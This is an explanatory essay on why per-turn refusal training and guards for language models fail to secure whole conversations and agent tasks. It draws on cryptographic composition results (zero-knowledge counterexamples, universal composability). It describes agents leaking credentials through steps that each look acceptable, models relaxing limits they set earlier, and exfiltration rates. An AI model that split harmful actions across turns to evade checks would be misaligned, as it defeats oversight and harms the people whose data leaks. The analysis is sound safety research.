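# Why safety properties fail to compose across interaction turns

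## Safety of a turn and safety of a whole interaction

Companies that offer large language models train them to decline harmful requests, and many also run separate software that screens requests and replies. Most of these safeguards work on one exchange at a time. But users hold long conversations with the models and give them tasks with many steps, and an interaction can cause harm even if each exchange in it looked acceptable.

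Computer scientists call the general problem composition. When several components, or several runs of one component, operate in sequence or at the same time, the results of one can affect another, and the question is which properties of the parts the whole keeps. Cryptographers know of protocols that are secure when two parties run them once but insecure when the same parties run them twice, and they have worked out what kind of guarantee still holds under repetition. For language models, the question is when a series of safe turns makes a safe interaction. A short proof gives sufficient but demanding conditions.

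### Turns, histories and trajectories

A turn is one exchange, or one step of an agent, in which the model receives input and produces a reply or an action. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program connects to tools, such as a file system or an email account, and runs in a loop until the task is done. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through typed commands, describes the loop formally. The agent starts from a task x. At step t it chooses an action aₜ, with probabilities that depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment returns an observation oₜ, such as the contents of a file, and the agent adds the action and the observation to its record.

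The history hₜ is the record of the interaction before turn t, so h₁ = x and hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ). The trajectory τ is the sequence (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …) through the last step. A conversation fits the same description if the model's reply is the action and the user's next message is the observation.

A per-turn check, written safe(h, a), returns true or false for a single action a after a history h. The model may perform this check itself, by refusing, or a guard may perform it. A guard is software outside the model that inspects inputs, replies or actions and can block them. A trajectory-level property, written Φ(τ), is true or false of the entire trajectory, such as "no confidential data leaves the company".

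*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), a study of how agents slide into violations, gives an example of an interaction that is unsafe even though each step looks safe on its own. An agent reads an internal file that contains credentials, such as a server password, and then sends an email. Both actions are part of the agent's job, and a reviewer who looked at either one alone would approve it, but together they amount to a data leak.

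Whether anything has leaked depends on what the email contains. Dhodapkar and Pishori's classifier uses the type of tool and cannot inspect the text of a message, so their rules count any irreversible network action after access to credentials as a violation. This stricter rule is easier to reason about, so let Φ be the property that once the agent has read credentials, it sends no email outside the company.

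### How refusal training works

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The training data includes harmless requests because a model that saw only harmful ones could score perfectly by refusing everything. The training set in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) has two harmless requests for every harmful one. The target reply to each harmful request is a refusal drawn at random from twenty stock sentences, such as "I can't assist with that."

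In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to be more likely to produce the target replies. OpenAI uses a more elaborate version, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes. Every prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what a safe output is. The developers attach the specification to the prompt, have a reasoning model answer it, and discard unsafe answers with the help of a second model. They then train on the original prompt without the specification, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason from them without being shown them.

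A second stage of training uses comparisons or grades. In preference training, each example consists of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, and training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. For harmless prompts, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) pairs a helpful answer with a needless refusal. Most of its harmful prompts yield no pair, because the model never complies with them after the first stage. In reinforcement learning, the alternative, the model writes its own replies and a reward model grades them. Yuan and colleagues grade each reply from 0 to 1 for adherence to the safety policy (s) and for helpfulness (h), then multiply the grades to get the reward, r = h · s. A seriously unsafe reply gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers a useful alternative can still get a fairly high one.

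Earlier OpenAI models such as o3 learned which requests to answer and which to refuse, so o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused the same question in blunter words. GPT-5 instead learned from grades on its output. But the unit of grading stayed the same, since both reward models take the prompt and the assistant's final response.

There are practical reasons to grade single replies rather than whole conversations. A preference pair needs two replies to the same prompt, but two conversations no longer share a prompt once the replies differ and the user reacts to them. A grade on a whole conversation also doesn't show which reply earned it. And a conversation needs a paid tester or a second model to play the user, whereas developers can reuse stored prompts. A stored prompt may contain earlier turns, but the grade still applies only to the final reply.

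Laboratories have made some progress beyond this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to read a request in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry such signs into later conversations. On internal tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The work covers only those areas so far.

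OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that training for agent tasks penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during the task, and teaches the model to stop for the user's approval before steps such as certain emails and purchases. OpenAI's standard tests grade the last reply in a conversation, but its newer mental health tests include a simulated user who reacts to the model, and they grade every reply.

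Results from single-turn tests and whole-conversation tests can differ widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without the instructions Anthropic adds in its own product, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single prompts that posed a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations on the same subject, with another model playing the user, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60%, with a margin of 14 points. With the product's instructions, the figures were 100% and 94%. The whole gap cannot be attributed to length, because the test cases and grading differ, and a long conversation fails if any part of it does. But Anthropic's reviewers saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had set earlier in the conversation, which Anthropic lists as an area for improvement.

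### When checking each turn is enough

Computer scientists use the term "safety property" in a narrower sense than in everyday speech. A property Φ is a safety property if every trajectory that violates it has a finite bad prefix, meaning an opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy Φ. In the example, the bad prefix ends when an agent that has read the credentials sends its email. By contrast, "the agent eventually deletes its temporary copy of the file" is not a safety property if the task has no time limit. However long the agent has kept the copy, it could still delete it at the next step, so a violation has no finite bad prefix.

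Suppose now that a check rules on each proposed action, and that the agent refuses, meaning that it does nothing further at that turn, whenever the check returns false. Then the following proposition holds. Every trajectory satisfies Φ if

1. each check has access to all of the history that bears on Φ;
2. Φ is a requirement on single trajectories, and every violation has a bad prefix;
3. the check is correct on every history that can arise, which means that it never returns true for an action that could complete a bad prefix, whatever observation comes back;
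4. every effect that matters to Φ passes through the check;
5. refusing is always a safe option: Φ is still attainable before the first action, and a refusal never completes a bad prefix.

The proof is by induction on the number of turns. A history is bad if it is a bad prefix. By premise 5, the history before the first action is not bad. Assume that hₜ is not bad. By premise 4, anything the agent does next that matters to Φ is an action the check has evaluated, and by premise 1 the check can use everything relevant in hₜ. If the check returned true, hₜ₊₁ is not bad by premise 3. If it returned false, the agent refuses, and hₜ₊₁ is not bad by premise 5. So no history along the trajectory is bad. Now suppose the trajectory violated Φ. By premise 2 it would contain a bad prefix, and every history extending that prefix would also be bad, because any continuation of that history also continues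 the prefix. This contradicts the induction, so the trajectory satisfies Φ.

In the example, the check on the email receives a history that includes the file with the password. It returns false, so the agent does not send the email and Φ holds. This resolves the puzzle of how two acceptable steps could make an unacceptable whole. The second step was never acceptable after the first, and it seemed acceptable only to a reviewer who had not seen the first.

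The proposition guarantees only safety. A check that returns false for every action meets its conditions, but it stops the agent from doing any work. Premise 1 matters here because a check that receives only the email must give the same answer whether or not the agent has read the credentials. Such a check can either let the leak through or block all outside email.

### What refusal training leaves open

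Refusal training on single replies establishes none of the five premises by itself, so the safety of the whole trajectory does not follow from it. The trajectory may still be safe, because the premises are sufficient but nobody has shown that they are necessary. A model might behave well over long tasks for reasons the proof does not capture. OpenAI tested for something close to the leak in the example by giving agents deliberately ambiguous instructions in workplace applications, including email. GPT-6 Astra had a data-exfiltration rate of 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress, but it comes from observing whole tasks, and nobody could have derived it from the models' scores on single replies.

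A chat model usually has the earlier turns in its input, but training on isolated requests gives it no practice in using them, and it can have a fact in its input without weighing it. Sometimes the relevant fact is not in the input at all. For example, the agent or another copy of it may have read the password file in yesterday's session. OpenAI's safety summaries address this problem in one narrow field.

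Whether Φ has bad prefixes depends on the requirement itself, so training cannot change it. Some confidentiality requirements concern what an outsider could infer by comparing several trajectories, so checking a single trajectory cannot show whether they are met.

The hardest premise to meet is that the model is correct on every history that can arise. A training set contains finitely many histories, and the histories that arise in use depend partly on the model's own earlier replies. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) define a model's risk over T turns as the expected number of unsafe replies. They prove that, without assumptions about coverage, the training loss on a fixed set of preference pairs gives no useful upper bound on that risk. Two models can have exactly the same loss while their risks differ by T, the largest difference possible, because they can agree on everything in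 the training set and disagree everywhere else.

Li and colleagues also prove when single-turn training does carry over. Suppose that at certain training prompts the training has cut the probability of an unsafe next word by a factor of at least e^Δ. Suppose next that each covered point in a conversation corresponds to such a prompt, with the same harmful intent. In moving from the prompt to the conversation, the trained model's unsafe probability may rise, and the original model's may fall, by a factor of at most e^ε. Then

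risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε−Δ))] · B + L.

Here B is the original model's unsafe probability, summed over the points that the trained model reaches in conversation, ρ is the share of B that lies at covered points, and L is any increase in unsafe probability at uncovered points. With the invented values ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the bound is about 31% of B. If ε rises to 1.5, the bound rises to B and no longer guarantees any reduction. The bound therefore depends on coverage and on how similar a conversation is to the prompt that stands in for it, and both can get worse as the attack grows longer.

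Even this result does not establish the premise. The risk in the theorem is a sum over turns of replies that are unsafe given their history. If "unsafe" is defined by inspecting replies one by one, an interaction made up of acceptable replies has zero risk, even if the interaction as a whole violates Φ. To secure Φ, one would have to define an unsafe reply as one that could complete a bad prefix and label the training data accordingly.

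Measurements suggest that a safe first reply is a poor guide to whether later replies will be safe. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in medical conversations where the user declares an intention to treat themselves. Of 4,000 conversations, 2,915 began with a safe reply, but 1,789 of those (61.4%) later contained an unsafe one, usually at the next turn.

The fourth premise concerns how the system is built more than the model's judgement. A reward that depends only on the prompt and the final response does not block tool calls. An agent may have sent an email several steps before it writes the closing message that the reward model grades, and a refusal in that message does not unsend the email. Blocking such actions requires software outside the model that checks every tool call before it runs.

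Models are trained as if refusal were harmless. It usually is in a conversation about dangerous chemicals, but it may not be in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent has put a temporary copy of the password file on a shared drive, and the company requires that the copy be gone by step 20. This requirement is a safety property in the formal sense, because if the copy is still there after step 20, no later action can undo the violation. If the agent still has to delete the copy at step 20 and refuses to act, its refusal violates the requirement.

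## A proof system that is secure once and insecure twice

Cryptographers ran into the problem of composition soon after Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldreich and Oren (1994) point out in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* that the original definition does not guarantee that two such proofs together reveal nothing, a result they compare to a sum of zeros being zero. A protocol can meet that definition when the parties run it once, yet reveal a secret with certainty when they run it twice.

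### Proving a statement without showing the evidence

Two programs, a prover and a verifier, start with the same statement x. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier should nearly always accept a true statement from an honest prover, and should have at most a tiny chance of accepting a false one from any prover.

A standard example uses a graph, which is a set of dots with lines between some of them. The prover claims that one can colour every dot red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Such a colouring can be very hard to find. The prover has one but does not want to show it. In a protocol that Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised in 1986, the prover permutes the three colours at random and sends a commitment to the colour of each dot. A commitment is a piece of data that hides a value that the sender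 can later reveal but cannot change. The verifier picks one line, and the prover reveals the colours of the two dots it joins. The verifier sees two different colours chosen at random, as it expected.

If the graph has no proper colouring, at least one line joins two dots of the same colour, but the verifier may not pick that line. With 1,000 lines, a cheating prover can escape detection in a single run 99.9% of the time. The parties therefore repeat the protocol, and after 10,000 runs the chance of escaping detection is about 1 in 22,000. Because these proofs are ordinarily repeated, it matters in practice whether they still give nothing away when run more than once.

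### The simulator

It is hard to define what it means to learn nothing. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, illustrates this with encryption. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message may already know that the original is in English, so a definition cannot require that the eavesdropper know nothing about it. Cryptographers instead compare what the eavesdropper can work out with the encrypted message and without it. If there is no difference, the eavesdropper has learned nothing from the encrypted message.

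For zero-knowledge proofs, the comparison uses a simulator, a program that receives only the statement x and produces the record of an imaginary conversation. A proof is zero-knowledge if for every efficient verifier, including one that departs from the protocol, there is an efficient simulator whose records no efficient test can tell apart from records of real conversations about true statements. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, the length of x. The test may do better than guessing by a negligible amount, which means an amount that falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c once n is large enough.

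The simulator for the colouring protocol has no proper colouring. It puts a random colour in each box and hands the closed boxes to the verifier's program, which picks a line. If the colours at the two ends of the line differ, the simulator opens those two boxes and keeps the record. If they match, which happens about a third of the time, it discards the record and starts again. The finished record looks like a real one, so a verifier could have produced it without the prover. A real prover cannot cheat this way, because it cannot erase a failed attempt from the verifier's memory.

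### One run and then another

Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990), in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, constructed their counterexample from two ingredients. One is a function K that assigns a yes or a no to every string x and that no efficient algorithm can compute. The value K(x) is the secret. The other is a set Sₙ of strings, each 4n bits long, for every length n. No efficient algorithm can find a member of Sₙ except with negligible probability, and none can tell a random member from a random string of the same length. The prover has unlimited computing power, so it can compute K and recognise members of Sₙ. A run has three steps:

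1. The verifier sends a random string s of 4n bits.
2. The prover checks whether s is in Sₙ. If it is, the prover replies with K(x). If it is not, the prover replies with s₀, a random member of Sₙ.
3. The verifier accepts.

This is pointless as a proof, since the verifier accepts every x. Goldreich and Krawczyk wanted the simplest possible example, and they note that one can modify any zero-knowledge proof the same way.

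In a toy version with n = 32, each string has 128 bits, and the prover holds a hidden list of 2³² strings (about 4.3 billion), drawn at random. The verifier's string is on the list with probability 2³²/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁹⁶, or about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸, so in practice the prover always replies with a string from the list.

The simulator for a single run ignores the verifier's string and replies with 128 random bits. Its records differ from real ones in two ways. First, a real prover would reveal the secret if the verifier's string were on the list, but the probability of this is only 2⁻⁹⁶. Second, a real reply comes from the list and the simulator's almost certainly does not, but a verifier without the list cannot tell the difference. In the theorem itself, the two properties of Sₙ keep a match improbable and the replies indistinguishable for every efficient verifier, even one that chooses its string cleverly,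 so one run is zero-knowledge.

In the second run, a dishonest verifier sends back the string s₀ it received in the first. The prover finds s₀ on the list and reveals the secret. This works every time, even if the second run concerns a different statement x′ of the same length, because Sₙ depends only on the length. No efficient simulator can imitate the pair of runs, because its records would have to contain the correct value of K(x′) almost every time. Anyone could then compute K by running the simulator, but K was chosen so that no efficient algorithm can compute it.

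The second run succeeds because the verifier can use the first reply in a later conversation with a prover that can recognise it. By itself, the reply is no more useful to the verifier than random bits. Accumulated small risks do not explain the success. If the prover answered every wrong string with a plain "no", each new guess would still have a chance of about 2⁻⁹⁶, and even a million runs would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶. The original definition covers only what the verifier can compute alone after a run, so it misses the reply's use in a later one.

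The prover follows its instructions in both runs, but it mistakenly treats the second run as though it were the first. Premise 1 of the proposition excludes this situation, because the prover decides to reveal the secret without considering a relevant part of the history. If the prover kept a record of the strings it had handed out and refused to accept them, the verifier in the toy version would have to guess again. The record would have to cover runs with every verifier, however, because one verifier could pass its string to another.

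### When the prover is an ordinary computer

The counterexample depends on the prover having unlimited computing power, which real provers do not have. Birrell and Vadhan prove in *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* (2009) that if the prover is efficient, a proof that meets the original definition stays zero-knowledge through any fixed number of successive runs on the same statement.

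To see why, suppose we replace the record of the first of two runs with a simulated one, and the verifier then continues to the second run with the real prover. If the outcome differed noticeably from what would follow a real first run, the second run would be a test that distinguishes simulated records from real ones. With an efficient prover, that test would be efficient, and by definition no efficient test can distinguish them. The prover in Goldreich and Krawczyk's protocol, however, can perform a test that no efficient algorithm can, and uses it to accept a real s₀ from the first run and reject a simulated one.

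The prover must also have no information that the tests in the definition lack. Birrell and Vadhan construct a second protocol in which the prover is efficient but holds an extra string that lets it recognise members of the hidden set. If the tests may use only x and the record, this protocol is zero-knowledge when run once but not when run twice. (The proof assumes that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no efficient algorithm, which nearly all computer scientists believe.) Roughly, the original definition continues to hold over a fixed number of runs exactly when the tests are at least as powerful as the prover. Birrell and Vadhan left open what happens when the number of runs grows with n, because their construction builds each simulator on top of the previous one and the running time may grow too quickly.

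### A verifier who already has information

The usual fix is a stronger definition, which Goldreich and Oren call auxiliary-input zero knowledge. The verifier may start with any information z, such as records of earlier conversations, and the simulator receives the same z. The simulator's records must be indistinguishable from real ones for every z. The verifier must be able to compute from z alone anything it can compute from z and a conversation with the prover.

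Goldreich and Krawczyk's protocol fails this definition in a single run. Let z be a member of Sₙ. The verifier sends z and receives K(x), while a simulator that has only x and z cannot compute K(x). We can therefore find the flaw by analyzing a single run, provided the analysis allows for a verifier that already has information from an earlier run.

Goldreich and Oren prove that, under the stronger definition, a sequence of zero-knowledge proofs is itself zero-knowledge. The simulator for k runs uses the simulators for the individual runs in order, giving each one the record so far as its z. To show that no efficient test can tell the simulated records from real ones, let Dᵢ stand for records in which the first i runs are real and the rest are simulated, so that D₀ is entirely simulated and Dₖ is entirely real. Suppose some efficient test accepted records from D₀ and Dₖ with probabilities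 that differed by δ. Then for some i, its acceptance probabilities for Dᵢ₋₁ and Dᵢ would differ by at least δ/k. These differ only in whether run i is real or simulated, so the test could be used to tell the real run from the simulated one when the verifier starts with some particular record of the earlier runs as z. The definition rules this out for every z.

The same argument bounds the error. If no test can do better than ε against any single run, none can do better than kε against a sequence of k runs. With ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ and a thousand runs, this bound is below 2⁻⁷⁰.

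The stronger definition also required very little extra work from designers. Goldreich and Oren observed that every zero-knowledge proof known at the time already met it, because the security proofs used simulators that work with any verifier, whatever information it holds.

### Two runs at the same time

Goldreich and Oren's theorem applies to runs that follow one another. In parallel runs, the parties exchange the first messages of all runs, then the second messages, and so on, so a verifier can use a reply from one run while another is still open. Goldreich and Krawczyk show that even auxiliary-input zero knowledge can fail in parallel runs.

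The example replaces the single hidden set with 2ⁿ hidden sets, numbered 1 to 2ⁿ, and uses two protocols. In the first, here called the challenge protocol, the prover picks a random number i and announces it. The verifier later sends a string, and if the string is in set i, the prover reveals K(x). In the second, the supply protocol, the verifier names any number j and the prover replies with a random member of set j.

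The challenge protocol is safe on its own because the prover draws a new number each time, and no verifier can arrive with members of more than a tiny fraction of the sets. A verifier with members of a million different sets would succeed with a probability of about 1 in 4,300 if n = 32, but only about 2⁻¹⁰⁸ if n = 128. The supply protocol is safe on its own because its reply looks like random bits. When the two run in parallel, a dishonest verifier proceeds as follows:

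1. In the challenge protocol, it receives the number i.
2. In the supply protocol, it asks for a member of set i and receives a string r.
3. In the challenge protocol, it sends r and receives the secret.

The attack would fail if the verifier had to finish one protocol before starting the other. If the supply protocol ran first, the verifier would have to name j before the prover had drawn i, and the two would match with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. If the challenge protocol ran first, the string would arrive too late to answer the challenge. Goldreich and Krawczyk also merge the two into a single protocol in which the verifier chooses the role, and running two copies of it in parallel leaks the secret.

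A proof system that is secure in one run can be insecure in two simultaneous runs even when the prover is efficient. In another of Birrell and Vadhan's constructions, two people have agreed on a secret key by exchanging public messages, and the prover holds the private random numbers that one of them used. The verifier chooses between two options. In the first, the prover demonstrates in zero knowledge that it has one person's private numbers. In the second, the verifier gives such a demonstration, and the prover responds with its own and then sends the key. A single run reveals nothing new, because a verifier with either person's private numbers could already compute the key. But a dishonest verifier can open two runs at once, choose a different option in each, and relay messages between them. The demonstration from one copy of the prover then persuades the other copy to send the key. The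 result assumes that secure key agreement exists, with the technical condition that the prover can recognise a valid exchange.

All these protocols are contrived, and for decades it was unclear whether parallel runs could break a protocol that someone had designed for use. *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum, 2021) proves that they can break the colouring protocol. With a natural choice of locked box, enough parallel runs are no longer zero-knowledge, assuming that a widely studied problem called learning with errors is hard. The proof needs about as many runs as one would use to make the prover's chance of cheating negligible. Goldreich, in comments on the paper, notes that the theorem refutes the claim that parallel runs are safe with every kind of locked box. They may still be safe with some specially designed kind.

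### A harmless yes or no

Information can also leak between protocols with different purposes. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* gives an example that goes back to a 1995 observation by Rackoff. Two parties run a key-exchange protocol that gives them both a secret key no outsider can work out. With one added instruction, a party replies "yes" to any message that equals the key and "no" to any other.

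The addition is harmless as long as the parties do not use the key. An outsider who guesses a 128-bit key at random has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of getting a "yes", and a "no" rules out only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. But parties exchange keys to use them. Suppose one of them encrypts a "buy" or "sell" order to a broker by combining it with the key bit by bit. The operation, written ⊕, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so applying it twice with the same string restores the original.

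With two-bit strings, let "buy" be 01, "sell" be 10 and the key be 11. If the order is "buy", the attacker intercepts 11 ⊕ 01 = 10. The attacker guesses that the order is "buy", computes the key that would follow, 10 ⊕ 01 = 11, and sends it to the other party, who replies "yes". If the order is "sell", the attacker intercepts 11 ⊕ 10 = 01, makes the same guess and sends 01 ⊕ 01 = 00, and the reply is "no". Since only two orders are possible, the "no" also reveals the order, and the attacker can compute the key as 01 ⊕ 10 = 11. A longer key would not prevent this, because the intercepted message would still leave only two possible keys.

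The encryption is also perfectly secure on its own if the parties use each key only once. The leak arises because both protocols depend on the same key. Once an outsider has narrowed down the possibilities, a reply that was previously useless to them settles which possibility is correct. Canetti adds that some prominent definitions of secure key exchange do not rule out this weakness.

### From proofs to conversations

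Like the original definition of zero knowledge, a test of a language model that starts from a blank history leaves out what the other party learned earlier. In both cases, it is a mistake to infer that a system is safe with anyone because it is safe with a party who has no earlier information. A single counterexample refutes that inference as a general rule. Any premise added to justify it has to cover people who already have information, including information from the model itself.

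The analogy is closest for separate sessions with a model that has no memory of past sessions. Like Goldreich and Krawczyk's prover, the model treats each session as the first, while the user keeps every reply and can bring it to the next session or to another open at the same time. The analogy is looser within a single conversation, where the model is more like a prover that keeps a record but may fail to consult it.

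We also cannot infer from the counterexamples how often real conversations go wrong. Cryptographers designed most of these protocols to fail, while developers train models to behave well, so the rate has to be measured. Birrell and Vadhan's results give another reason for caution, because the sequential failure requires a prover that can recognise something the tests in the definition cannot. Models often have knowledge or skills that their users lack, but nobody has shown that this advantage has the same effect in dialogue.

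The analogy is weakest at the repair. Goldreich and Oren could prove their theorem because the simulator defines exactly what it means to learn nothing new, and because its error is negligible for every verifier and every z. Refusal training has neither. Its success rates are measured on samples of prompts, and no one has defined a simulator for a chat reply. Such a simulator would have to produce whatever a given user could have worked out without the model. A reply about chemistry might tell a student nothing beyond a textbook, yet supply the one detail that another reader was missing. Developers who grade that reply by itself have to assume what the reader already knows, and the grade does not carry over to a reader who knows more.

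## What universal composability guarantees, and why per-turn refusal does not qualify

Goldreich and Oren's theorem covers only zero-knowledge proofs whose runs don't overlap. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) gives a definition of security for nearly any cryptographic task, including signing a document or agreeing on a key. A protocol that meets this definition when analyzed alone stays secure alongside any number of other programs, including ones written after the analysis. A developer who examines a language model one turn at a time would like a similar guarantee for whole conversations.

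### A trusted party as the specification

Definitions of security that list what a protocol must do tend to leave something out. In one kind of sealed-bid auction, every bidder sends a commitment to a bid and opens it after the deadline. Canetti uses a scheme by Torben Pedersen to show that such an auction needs more than commitments that hide the bid and stop the bidder from changing it. In Pedersen's scheme, the auctioneer publishes two numbers, g and h. To commit to a bid x, a bidder picks a random r and sends c = gˣ · hʳ, working modulo a large prime. A rival who multiplies c by g gets a commitment to x + 1 without knowing x.

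A toy version uses g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23. A bidder who commits to 4 with r = 3 computes 2⁴ · 3³ = 432 and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 18. The rival doubles this to 36 and sends its remainder, 13. After the deadline, the bidder reveals 4 and 3, and the rival reveals 5 and 3. The rival's opening is valid because 2⁵ · 3³ = 864 also leaves 13. The rival outbids the first bidder by one, even though no bid leaked early and nobody changed a bid.

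Universal composability, or UC, specifies the task by an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that follows a short program, instead of listing attacks to prevent. For commitments, the trusted party takes a value from the sender, tells the receiver only that it has one, and reveals the value when the sender says so. The rival's attack would not work here because the rival must submit a bid of its own and has nothing to multiply.

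The definition of universal composability compares two executions. In the real one, the parties run the protocol π in the presence of an adversary A, which controls some of the parties and part of the network. In the ideal one, the parties pass their inputs to the functionality F and receive its outputs. A simulator S replaces the adversary and receives only the information F is programmed to reveal. Both executions include an environment E, a program that represents everything else, such as human users, other protocols and other attackers. E supplies the inputs, reads the outputs and can exchange messages with A or S at any time. At the end, it outputs a single bit, its guess about which execution it was in.

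The protocol π UC-realises F if

for every A there is an S such that for every E, |Pr(E outputs 1 with π and A) − Pr(E outputs 1 with F and S)| is negligible.

All three programs must be efficient. The order of the quantifiers matters because S may depend on A, but a single S must prevent every environment from distinguishing the protocol from the trusted party, including environments designed with full knowledge of S. If the condition holds, an attacker could achieve against the trusted party anything an attacker can achieve against the protocol. The same definition can compare π with another protocol φ instead of F, and if the condition holds there, π UC-emulates φ.

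Analysts need to find a simulator only for the dummy adversary, which just relays messages between the environment and the protocol. This covers every adversary A because the environment can carry out the rest of A's strategy itself.

### Replacing one copy at a time

Suppose a protocol π UC-realises F, and a larger protocol ρ, such as the auction, uses any number of copies of F. The composition theorem states that if we replace every copy of F in ρ with a copy of π, the resulting protocol UC-emulates ρ. An auction that is secure with imaginary trusted parties is therefore also secure with real commitments that UC-realise F, but Pedersen's scheme does not meet this definition.

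For the proof, let ρ use k copies of π. An attacker on the finished system may use what it learns from one copy against another. The simulator for the whole system runs this attacker and connects it to k copies of the single-run simulator, one in place of each copy of π. Let Hᵢ be the system in which the first i copies are real and the rest are ideal. As in Goldreich and Oren's proof, an environment that could distinguish H₀ from Hₖ with advantage δ could distinguish some Hᵢ₋₁ from Hᵢ with advantage at least δ/k.

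Those two systems differ in a single copy, so we can build a new environment that runs the old environment, ρ and the other k − 1 copies inside itself and leaves that one copy outside. The new environment would distinguish a single run of π from F with advantage δ/k. That advantage is negligible by assumption, and an efficient system has at most polynomially many copies, so δ is negligible too.

Goldreich and Oren could summarise the earlier runs in a string z because those runs were over. Overlapping runs cannot be summarised this way, because they are still going on and react to what happens in run i. An environment can represent them, but only if it can communicate with the adversary during the run. In a definition that Canetti had published a year earlier, the environment communicated with the adversary once before the run and once after it. That definition guarantees composition only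 if no two runs are active at the same time, apart from simple nesting. It does not cover the parallel attack on zero-knowledge proofs, in which the verifier takes a number from one open run and brings a string back into it.

The change makes simulation much harder. The simulator for the colouring protocol discards a failed attempt and starts again. UC proofs cannot use this standard technique, because the simulator cannot reset an environment that has already received part of the conversation.

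### Where a chat and an agent task fall

Canetti sorts the ways of combining protocols by five parameters. The table places conversations and agent tasks on each.

| Parameter | Options, from mild to demanding | A chat | An agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | in sequence; nested; in parallel rounds; in any order | turns come in sequence, but a user can keep several chats open | tool calls and helper agents may overlap |
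| Inputs | the same each time; fixed in advance; chosen along the way | the user writes each message after reading the last reply | each step depends on earlier results, some of which outsiders wrote |
| Programs | copies of one protocol; arbitrary others | the same model, plus anything else the user consults | the model, its tools and any service they reach |
| Shared state | none; some | the transcript, and sometimes a memory across chats | the transcript, files and passwords |
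| Number of runs | fixed; bounded in advance; unbounded | limited within one chat, open-ended across chats | whatever the task needs, up to a budget |

Both kinds of interaction fall at or near the demanding end of almost every row. One milder case is a helper agent that runs from start to finish while its caller waits. This is nesting, for which the older definition would suffice. But outsiders can influence an agent's inputs at any step, and a developer does not know in advance which other programs will be running.

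The last row matters for testing. Canetti notes that for most settings of the other parameters, and for every number i, some protocol is secure when i copies run together but insecure when i + 1 do. So without a further argument, success in ten-turn conversations does not imply success in eleven-turn ones.

### What the guarantee costs

Any definition that composes as well as UC must be nearly as strong. *General Composition and Universal Composability in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2003) shows that a protocol that stays secure when run concurrently with arbitrary other protocols already satisfies a relaxed variant of UC, in which the simulator may depend on the environment as well as on the adversary. In newer versions of Canetti's framework, this variant is equivalent to UC. Intuitively, Lindell's result holds because an arbitrary surrounding protocol can do anything an environment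 can, including requiring the adversary to respond during a run.

UC is often impossible to achieve. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in 2001 that no protocol between two parties UC-realises the ideal commitment if they have only an authenticated channel. Suppose the sender is dishonest. In the ideal execution, the simulator must give the trusted party the committed value at the moment of commitment, so it must work out the value from the sender's messages. It cannot rewind the sender, and it has no information that an honest receiver lacks. An honest receiver could therefore run the simulator's program and learn the value too, so the commitment would hide nothing. Similar results hold for coin tossing, zero-knowledge proofs and almost all non-trivial deterministic functions of two parties' inputs. By Lindell's theorem, no cleverer definition of security under concurrent composition avoids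 these impossibility results.

A trusted set-up gives the simulator the advantage it needs. One example is a random string that all parties can read but none of them chose. The ideal execution has no such string, so the simulator makes one up and can pick one for which it holds a hidden key. Practically every task then becomes achievable under standard assumptions. According to Canetti, though, the protocols are secure only if everything else that uses the string uses it in one specific way. A registration authority gives a stronger result if it checks that each party knows the secret key for its public key. The protocols then remain secure alongside arbitrary others that use the same public keys. Known limits on message delays and clock differences also suffice.

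Some tasks need much less set-up. Standard definitions of secure encryption and digital signatures are essentially equivalent to UC definitions, and IKEv2, a widely used internet key-exchange protocol, meets the ideal specification for its task. General results without the extra set-up also exist when most parties are honest.

### An ideal refuser without memory

To apply the theorem to refusal, we need an ideal functionality that refuses. Let R be a trusted party that receives a single request and decides, under a fixed written policy, whether an answer to that request alone would be harmful. R refuses if it would be, gives a good answer otherwise, and then forgets the exchange. Training on single replies is meant to produce roughly this behaviour. We assume for now that it succeeds perfectly, so that no environment can tell the model from R.

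The theorem would then guarantee that any application built on the model behaves like the same application built on R. But R allows credentials to leak, because it checks reading the file and sending the email separately. The theorem preserves whatever the ideal functionality does, including its faults, so a model that perfectly emulates R would also be unsafe over several turns.

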